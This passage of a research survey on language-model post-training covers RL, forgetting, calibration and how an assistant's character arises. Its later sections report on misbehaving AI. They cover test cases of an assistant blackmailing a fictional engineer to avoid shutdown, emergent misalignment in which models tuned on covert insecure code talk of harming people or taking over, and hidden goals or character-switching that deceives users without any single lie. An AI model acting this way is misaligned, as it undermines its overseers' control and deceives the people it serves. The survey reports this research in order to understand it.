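*Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems into pairs, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. RL on these pairs led to higher accuracy on chains of three problems than RL on the original problems: 69.4% compared with 40.3% for a model with 4 billion weights, and 78.4% compared with 58.5% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may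 not be enough for combined tasks.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the form of models' solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and wrote expressions with structures absent from training. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)), and stayed unreliable on those that nest to the right. Pass@k would not reveal any of this, because it only records whether some answer was right.

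Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a less favourable result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They invented a number system with 11 symbols, so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Before RL, the model learned from examples with 2 to 5 steps, which worked forwards, backwards or in a random mixture of the two. Its accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 steps was:

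| Methods in the examples | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods quickly learned which one suited each kind of problem, and then became more accurate at using them. The model that only worked backwards improved from 38.9% to 96.0% at finding starting numbers, but it stayed at about 12% on the other kind of problem and never learned the missing method during RL.

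Krishnamurthy and colleagues also chained several such problems together. When the training examples before RL included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without chains of two, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL with chains of at least three. If the model hardly ever solved one, nearly every group would have had an advantage of zero.

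### The chess study

In July 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, took the question to chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They copied the stages of a language model:

- In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, predicted the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The vocabulary had only 81 tokens, and a move took four.
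- In SFT, the models trained on 33,000 puzzles. A pretrained model had proposed possible continuations for each position, and software arranged them into a written search, followed by the best line. The models therefore reasoned in chess moves, not in English.
- In RL, the models tried about 62,000 puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

For RL, Shen and colleagues used four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, each at several points in pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. They found that one formula described the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, $R$:

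$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of weights, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the computation spent on RL. The function $f$ gives the score at a reference amount of computation $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in $C$. For example, if $f$ were 40% and $g$ were 6 percentage points, a tenth of the reference computation would give a score of 34%.

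Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of RL grew. Loss predicted scores after extensive RL better than scores before it. Loss predicts scores much less well among commercial models, but those models differ in the amount and kind of RL they received. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL ($r = 0.84$). The formula stops holding as a model approaches a perfect score, because the gains shrink.

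The best split of computation between pretraining and RL depended on the budget, with nearly all of it going to pretraining when the budget was small. For the model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues used the formula to extrapolate to larger models, and estimated the best share at about 20% for 50 million weights and 28% for 680 million, at the budgets where each size first becomes the best choice. These figures are for pass@1. For pass@16, RL did little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of the same computation.

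To find out why, they compared the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened right moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a right move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already favoured. Raising all the probabilities to the same power, as in Karan and Du's method of sampling from a base model, described the changes only moderately well. RL therefore did more than sharpen existing preferences, and the wrong moves it reinforced help explain why pass@16 rose so little.

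A right move with a probability of 4% has a 28% chance of appearing at least once in eight independent attempts, which gives RL something to reward. But a puzzle often needs several right moves in a row. If three moves each had a probability of 4%, the model would find the whole solution about once in 15,600 attempts. After RL, the models searched more widely rather than more deeply, and still had trouble with lines longer than five moves.

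Shen and colleagues tested the formula on mathematics, using a language model with 1 billion weights. They saved 14 versions between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens, then gave each the same SFT and RL. Lower loss again predicted higher scores after RL, and more pretraining tokens predicted faster gains. This is early evidence from one model size and one pretraining run. The mathematics experiment included no equivalent to the analysis of individual chess moves, and chess puzzles with a single accepted solution are much more clearly defined than most problems people bring to a language model.

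### RL before pretraining is finished

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, June 2026) tested whether RL has to come after pretraining and SFT. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and tried different kinds of adaptation on versions saved during pretraining.

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL, even though it used only final answers, not worked solutions. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, some runs failed to improve while others that differed only in random seed succeeded, and the reported scores exclude the failed runs.

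Applying RL directly also raised pass@32, whereas applying it after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing others had observed comes from SFT, not RL. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in mathematics and still saw the base models overtake the RL-trained ones given enough attempts. The number of attempts may account for some of the disagreement, since 32 is often too few for a base model to catch up. An early version of a small model also has far more left to gain than a finished Qwen2.5.

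RL was less effective on the harder problems in MATH, where SFT did better. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining made the gains from RL much larger. Increasing the model's size to 4 billion weights raised its scores before RL but not the gain from RL. In general, the more problems a model could solve in several attempts before RL, the better it did afterwards. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*. In their mathematical toy model, RL works best on plentiful data that is not too hard for the pretrained model. But their version of RL involves no sampling, so it leaves out the problem of answers the model never writes.

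These results make the usual order of training look like a convention. A developer could start RL well before the end of pretraining, on problems the model sometimes solves, and might not need SFT first. It is less clear whether this saves anything, because Bansal and colleagues trained every version until it stopped improving, while Shen and colleagues studied how to spend a fixed budget and found that extra RL did not make up for a weak starting point.

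Bansal and colleagues also overlapped the stages by averaging an SFT update and an RL update at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one worked solution per problem, but lowered pass@1 somewhat. With about 23 varied worked solutions per problem, SFT alone beat RL on pass@32. More varied solutions also improved SFT in the comparisons of how well each method transfers.

### Long problems

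On long problems, sharpening is hard to distinguish from adding a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model will succeed 13% of the time. RL has taught it no new kind of step, but by Li and Liu's definition it has added an ability, because the model can now complete the proof in a realistic number of attempts.

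In 2026, AI systems built on models trained in these stages proved open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Such systems can therefore produce new results, but the proofs do not show which training stage supplied the ability. Giving the base model many attempts at the same conjecture would not settle that question either, because the base model in the example would almost certainly fail even after a million attempts, although it can already carry out every step of the proof.

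## What adaptation damages

A base model given many attempts can outperform its RL-tuned version. Adaptation also does other damage, but published figures often overstate it because a tuned model may fail a test by answering in the wrong format.

### Base models that beat their tuned versions

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their tuned versions. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, without worked examples in the prompt, the base model won in seven of the eight pairs. Some of the scores, all pass@20, were:

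| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 (1 trillion weights) | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Lost mathematical ability can't explain the 32.67-point gap for Llama3-70B. Without examples, the tuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights beat the tuned Kimi-K2 by 17 points, which is an implausible ranking of their mathematical skill. Adding eight examples removed most of the difference, and each side then won four of the eight pairs.

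The test conditions also differed. The tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, while a small language model extracted the answer from whatever the base models wrote. Each of a base model's 20 attempts began with a different token. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes 20 attempts nearly identical, so their pass@20 is close to a single-attempt score. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

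On MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 medical calculations, the base model outscored its tuned version in six of eight pairs. Llama3-70B scored 51.7 as a base model and 44.9 when tuned. Adding one worked example widened the gap to 61.6 against 42.5, so a lack of examples does not explain it. Varied guessing may be the reason, since the base Kimi-K2 led by 28 points on diagnosis scores, which are often small whole numbers, but trailed by 11 points on laboratory formulas. The published table probably also contains errors, because it gives two base models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, identical scores in six of seven categories.

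For a developer, the practical lesson is to give tuned models a few worked examples and to check whether "wrong" answers are merely misformatted.

The evidence from programming is better. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, tested seven pairs of code models on infilling, where the model writes a missing piece in the middle of a program, and on completion, where it continues a function from a description. Two of the five benchmarks gave these results:

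| Model | Infilling (SAFIM), base | Infilling, tuned | Completion (ClassEval), base | Completion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 48.0 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 69.7 | 57.4 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.3 | 23.6 | 47.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 64.3 | 11.0 | 56.6 | 60.4 |

Pretraining taught these models to fill gaps between special markers, and instruction data may contain few examples of that format. Tuned models often wrote the missing piece and then kept going, which breaks a program when the code after the gap is already there. In a sample of failures on SAFIM, surplus code accounted for 58% of the tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's failures and 10% of the base version's.

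Instruction tuning does not always cause large losses. When Chang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B themselves on public instruction data, its average infilling score fell by only about 2%. Its completion score rose from 35.9 to 59.3 on one benchmark and fell from 39.7 to 27.9 on the other, so the average obscures both changes. A code editor that makes suggestions as people type can use the base model to fill gaps and the tuned one to respond to requests.

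### Forgetting

Tuning changes weights that every task shares, and its loss contains nothing to stop those changes from making other answers worse.

Average scores can hide this, because learning one fact compensates for losing another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the share $F$ of questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly afterwards. Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that ran out. For questions with $k$ options and average accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, they subtract an estimate of that share:

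$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

If a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after adaptation, and 10% of its answers change from right to wrong, chance accounts for 3 of those 10 percentage points and forgetting for the other 7.

Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics usually improved. Some of the forgetting was again a matter of answer format, as when one family of models tuned on code gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. Mixing the base model's weights back into the tuned model, a popular remedy, did not reliably help.

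Narrow training does far more harm. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained the already tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one task at a time and measured the average change on several others, including competition mathematics and safety tests. For SFT, a larger Llama model wrote the answers. The figures are percentage points:

| Training task | Gain from SFT | Loss elsewhere | Gain from RL | Loss elsewhere |
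|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic game (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting from SFT, but the model then never reached the same score on the new task.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation for RL's advantage. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, a second correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 20% of the time. RL rewards both correct answers when the model writes them, so ideally it removes the wrong one and leaves the others at 75% and 25%. SFT on examples that show only the second answer pushes the model towards giving that answer every time. Both models end up always right, but the SFT model has moved much further from where it started.

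Shenfeld and colleagues measured this movement on prompts $x$ from the new task, with $\pi_0$ as the original model and $\pi$ as the tuned one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\bigr]$$

This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier, regardless of training method, and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the classifier was trained on the correct labels closest to its existing predictions. RL kept its advantage over ordinary SFT when wrong answers carried no penalty, so the benefit seems to come from training on the model's own outputs.

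Chen and colleagues agree that training on the model's own outputs reduces forgetting, but they found that the distance rule did not always hold. When they collected correct answers from the starting model once and used them for SFT, the model forgot much more than under RL for a similar gain. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because Shenfeld and colleagues proved that such answers follow the distribution closest to the starting model among all that are always correct. Perhaps repeated passes over a fixed sample pull the model towards those particular answers. Generating fresh answers before each pass left mild forgetting or none in two Qwen models, and it takes less compute than RL.

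Developers can also mix old data into the new, which is called replay. The old examples counteract changes that would damage earlier abilities. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that mixing in just 1% pretraining data significantly reduces forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replay allowed tuning at a high learning rate without the usual damage, although the models had only 6 million weights and the new task was Spanish text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) finds that replay can help with the new task too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a gain of up to 2.06 times in data efficiency with replay during midtraining, but its own experiments show that replay can't replace early exposure to a specialised subject.

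### New facts and false answers

Instruction data often contains facts that the base model does not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn such facts slowly, and that as they learn them, they start to give false answers to questions they used to get right.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it never got right, then tested it on other questions it had known:

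| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only, all weights | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The model picked up the question format in the first pass or two, before it had learned many new facts. Accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. Tuning on known facts alone caused no such decline, so the new facts were the cause.

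Teaching a model new facts can make it forget old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested why by teaching a model facts about invented places. Facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made it forget facts about real cities. Facts about places with random codes for names caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. The main cause in this experiment therefore seems to be interference between similar entries. The names would not have mattered if the model had run out of capacity, or if answering unfamiliar questions had taught it to guess. The experiment counts only errors on questions the model once answered correctly, so tuning may still teach models to guess about things they never knew.

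If developers don't need the new facts, they can train only the attention layers, as the table shows. If they do, they can use self-distillation. They tune the model briefly on known facts, save a copy $\theta_i$, and then continue on all the data with a loss that keeps the predictions near the copy's:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta_i} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

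This cut the decline from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

The damage was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the same model's accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the best of any run, but only 2.6 points below where it started. With self-distillation, its accuracy ended 3.1 points above the start, and its chat scores were slightly better than with normal tuning.

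Other remedies change the data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares ways of limiting the tuning data to facts the model has already learned, and cites work that adds the missing facts through continued pretraining before SFT. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few already-learned facts late in training also reduces false answers, which is much less work than filtering the whole dataset.

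### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort $n$ answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

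Pretraining encourages calibration. If "A" is the right continuation 60% of the time and "B" the other 40%, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. RL with a reward for correct answers instead pushes the probability of "A" towards 1, because always answering "A" gives an average reward of 0.6, while sampling with the calibrated probabilities gives only 0.52.

In the best-known measurement, from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), calibration error on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after post-training. This is old evidence about one model, but the mechanism applies to any training that rewards only the answer. Developers can correct much of the error by dividing the model's scores by a constant chosen on separate test questions, which lowers its confidence without changing which answer scores highest.

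Base models are not reliable sources of probabilities in general, though. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) compared models' probabilities with US population surveys, for example on how many people of a given age have used marijuana. A score of 0 meant no better than a crude baseline such as equal probabilities, and 100 meant indistinguishable from the survey. On questions about one characteristic at a time, the best open model averaged 22 when its probabilities were read from its choice of answer, and 41 when it was asked for the probability directly. Instruction tuning made no substantial difference, helping in some cases and hurting in others. The study tested knowledge of populations, not confidence in answers, so it doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result, but it does suggest that base models have little accuracy of this kind for tuning to damage.

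Tuned models also tend to give more uniform answers. Li and Liu's formula for RL with a penalty shows that a slight difference in reward can greatly change how often a model gives an answer. Suppose a base model tells two jokes equally often and raters slightly prefer one, giving it 0.2 more reward. If the penalty's strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the tuned model will tell the preferred joke 88% of the time. This loss of variety may also be why pass@k sometimes falls after RL.

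In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the loss of diversity to raters, who tend to prefer familiar-sounding text. They propose a prompt that asks for several answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, this raised diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking for one answer, so the tuned models had evidently kept much of the variety they no longer showed by default.

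### Too much pretraining

Tuning may do more damage to a model that was pretrained for longer. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares two instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After tuning, the version pretrained on more tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks.

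They attribute this to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. As pretraining continues, the same small change does more harm, even if it is random noise. At some point, the extra damage from tuning outweighs what the model learned from the extra text.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Shen and colleagues that models pretrained on more tokens improve faster during RL, but their experiments stayed far below the range where Springer and colleagues saw a decline. Their language model had 1 billion weights and at most 200 billion pretraining tokens, or 200 per weight. OLMo-1B had about 2,300 per weight at the earlier checkpoint and 3,000 at the later one. RL may also cause less of a decline if it changes the model less than SFT does, though none of these studies tested RL on a model as heavily pretrained as OLMo-1B.

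Large models are further from that range. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens come to about 840 per weight for the 7-billion-weight model and 180 for the 32-billion-weight one. The risk is greatest for small models that developers pretrain for a very long time, which they do because small models are cheap to run. A lower learning rate in tuning can delay the damage but may leave the model worse at the new task. Developers can also tune several late checkpoints and keep the one that performs best after tuning.

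## Where an assistant's character comes from

Assistants differ in behaviour as well as skills. One flatters its users, another refuses too much, and in some tests an assistant has blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. As with skills, it is disputed whether adaptation selects one of many characters the base model learned from its training text or creates a new one.

### The persona selection model

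Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set out the first view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They drew on ideas that other writers had developed since 2022. A persona is a character, such as a real person, a fictional one or an AI system, that a model can imitate because such characters appear in its training text. Marks and colleagues claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

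Researchers gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. To predict David's response, it had to represent what each character wants and knows. A chat template marks certain lines as the Assistant's, and the model predicts what that character would write.

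The persona selection model and the superficial alignment hypothesis both describe adaptation as selection, but the first is about character and the second is about knowledge and abilities. In the persona selection model, post-training can also change the selected persona considerably.

Some of the evidence comes from odd things that assistants write. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running some vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about its "secret goal", and the model completed it with making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. No plausible part of its post-training rewarded that goal. These examples show that human and fictional text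 affects what an assistant writes, but they are weaker evidence for a stable character, because most answers about sugar on the web use "our" and the researchers had supplied the words "secret goal".

Other behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, behaviour alone can hardly refute the theory.

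Evidence from inside the network is harder to dismiss. Marks and colleagues cite work that found an "Assistant axis", a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes assistant-like characters from others. Steering a tuned model away from the Assistant's end of this axis made it stop behaving as an AI assistant. The base models had the same axis, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. This resembles the earlier finding that tuning barely changed the direction for truth, though it changed the direction for refusal much more. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how common they are.

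### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can have unwanted effects on its behavior elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user. In unrelated conversations, the tuned models sometimes said they wanted to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. Explicitly asking for insecure code in the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely removes the effect, even though the code itself stays the same.

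According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would write it. The table shows how this could work with three kinds of writer and invented probabilities:

| Kind of writer | Before tuning | Chance of adding a security hole unasked | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
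| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 25% | 91% |

If the user asks for a security hole, all three writers would probably supply one, so the example barely changes the probability that any one of them is writing.

One weakness of this theory is that its prediction depends on starting numbers nobody has measured. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so after one example the most likely writer is a careless one. A malicious writer becomes more likely only as the insecure examples accumulate. With other starting numbers, the same theory would have predicted a sloppy assistant and no malice, so it explains emergent misalignment better than it would have predicted it. Models tuned on insecure code also still behave normally much of the time, so training doesn't simply replace one character with another.

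Another explanation does not involve characters. As with forgetting, the loss does not penalize changes to the model's answers outside programming. A change that makes all of the model's output more harmful may be easier for training to find than one confined to programming. This could also explain the effect of inoculation prompting. If the model gives an insecure line a probability of 2% when nobody asked for it and 80% when the user did, the loss on that line is 3.9 without the request and 0.2 with it, so training has much less to change when the request is included.

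Marks and colleagues cite two results that help separate these explanations. In the first, researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after tuning of this kind, and steering with it increased or reduced the misbehaviour. In pretraining text, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This favours the persona explanation, though the feature might represent harmful text more generally. In the second, tuning a model to use archaic names for birds made it say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. A general increase in harmfulness can't explain that answer, but the model could have adopted the persona of a writer from that period, or shifted towards the period's text without representing any particular writer.

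Simple forgetting is a poor explanation. Tuning on unrelated data can weaken a model's safety training, but if that were the cause, training on the same insecure code should do similar damage whether or not the user asked for it.

### Goals outside the character

If the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does, developers can make the system safe by giving this one character good intentions. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it does and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. AI researchers often picture the second extreme as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

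Post-training might also produce something between the two, a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to imitate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know, so the system deceives its users although none of its characters lies. A test that looks for signs of lying in the network might miss this.

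The experiments so far are not enough to choose between these views. Without the chat template, tuned models mostly continue text as base models do. Given only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 produced the closing lines of a data file in which such a sentence might appear. This counts against the shoggoth view, because a network with strong goals of its own would presumably pursue them without the template too.

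In another test, a user flips a coin to decide whether the assistant will work out a probability with dice (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* sentence, "it came up", it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held over many pairs of tasks, while Sonnet 4.5's base model was close to even. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Its traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or the network itself may have acquired the preferences.

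More reinforcement learning (RL) could make this account less accurate. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through RL alone, so RL can produce goal-directed behaviour with no character to copy. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why this has probably not happened in assistants: post-training may add little that is new, and reusing an existing character is the easiest way to fit the training data. The first reason depends on the unsettled dispute over whether RL adds abilities, and they expect it to weaken as developers use more computation for post-training. The second would no longer hold if developers rewarded behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

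Their impression is that the theory predicted behaviour no worse at the end of 2025 than at the beginning, although RL grew a great deal that year. This is an informal judgement by people who find the theory useful. RL might also keep the character but gradually distort it until it resembles nobody in the pretraining text. The Assistant would still explain the system's behaviour, but knowledge of human characters would no longer help predict it.

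### Changing the characters in the pretraining data

If assistants draw on the AI characters in their pretraining text, then changing those characters should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version used the ordinary data, and another used the same data with most text about AI filtered out. Two more used the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved well in one version and badly in the other. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

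The test had 4,174 questions. Each one described a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 of the questions, the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining data | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training, matching documents |
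|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | – |
| Ordinary + badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | between 9% and 34% |
| Ordinary + well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives results with a system prompt that told the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. All versions went through the same post-training, which used about 270,000 preference pairs and Olmo 3's instruction mixture of two million examples, 150,000 of them about safety. After this training, the ordinary model still did not come close to the one whose training data included well-behaved AI characters.

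The drop from 40% to 6% is the most convincing result for base models, because those questions had no matching documents. In the other set, each question had about 2,800 documents describing an AI that faced a similar choice and took the aligned option, which comes close to teaching the answers.

The results for documents about badly behaved AI characters don't fit the theory well. Before post-training, adding these documents raised the share of misaligned answers by six percentage points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. After post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. Timing may also matter, since adding the documents only near the end of base training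 did lead to a lasting increase in misalignment.

Two-choice questions are also a crude measure of character. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect weak preferences more than a disposition to misbehave, and 51% is about what guessing would produce. Choosing the right description of an action is also different from taking that action during a long task with real tools, and these models were too weak to attempt such tasks. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and used no RL after preference training.

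Training on the good examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, and scores on two of them, covering school science and everyday physical reasoning, fell by 11 points each. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training, or in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, lowered the average by just two points and kept most of the benefit. After post-training, the model trained with documents throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the final stage. Neither starting early nor using ten times as many synthetic documents made much difference.

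Tice and colleagues also found that good examples in pretraining did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. This is a little surprising if tuning on bad behaviour works by making a malicious character more likely, since the good examples should have made such a character less likely to begin with.

### Elasticity

Tice and colleagues were partly motivated by evidence that pretrained tendencies are hard to overwrite. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term "elasticity" for a tuned model's tendency to resist moving away from its pretrained behaviour and to return towards it easily under further tuning.

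Their theory treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. When new data disturbs the model, the change in how well it fits each earlier dataset $D_i$ is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

$$|D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{D_i}) \approx \text{constant}$$

$p_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities and $p_{D_i}$ for the dataset's. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs in a row, where the same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one. For Olmo 3, the formula implies that a disturbance would change the fit to the final instruction mixture about 1,700 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. But the derivation assumes that the model fits all the datasets jointly. Real training goes through them in order, and the experiments on forgetting show that the order matters a great deal.

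To measure resistance, Ji and colleagues split a tuning dataset into three parts and saved the model after training on each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backwards). The loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. In one comparison, for Llama 2 7B tuned on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. In another, the gap was only 0.0002.

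Going backwards was therefore consistently easier, but the reason is less clear. The two directions used different answers as training text, and some text is harder for any model to predict. Even the earliest version had been through a third of the tuning, so no run went back to the base model.

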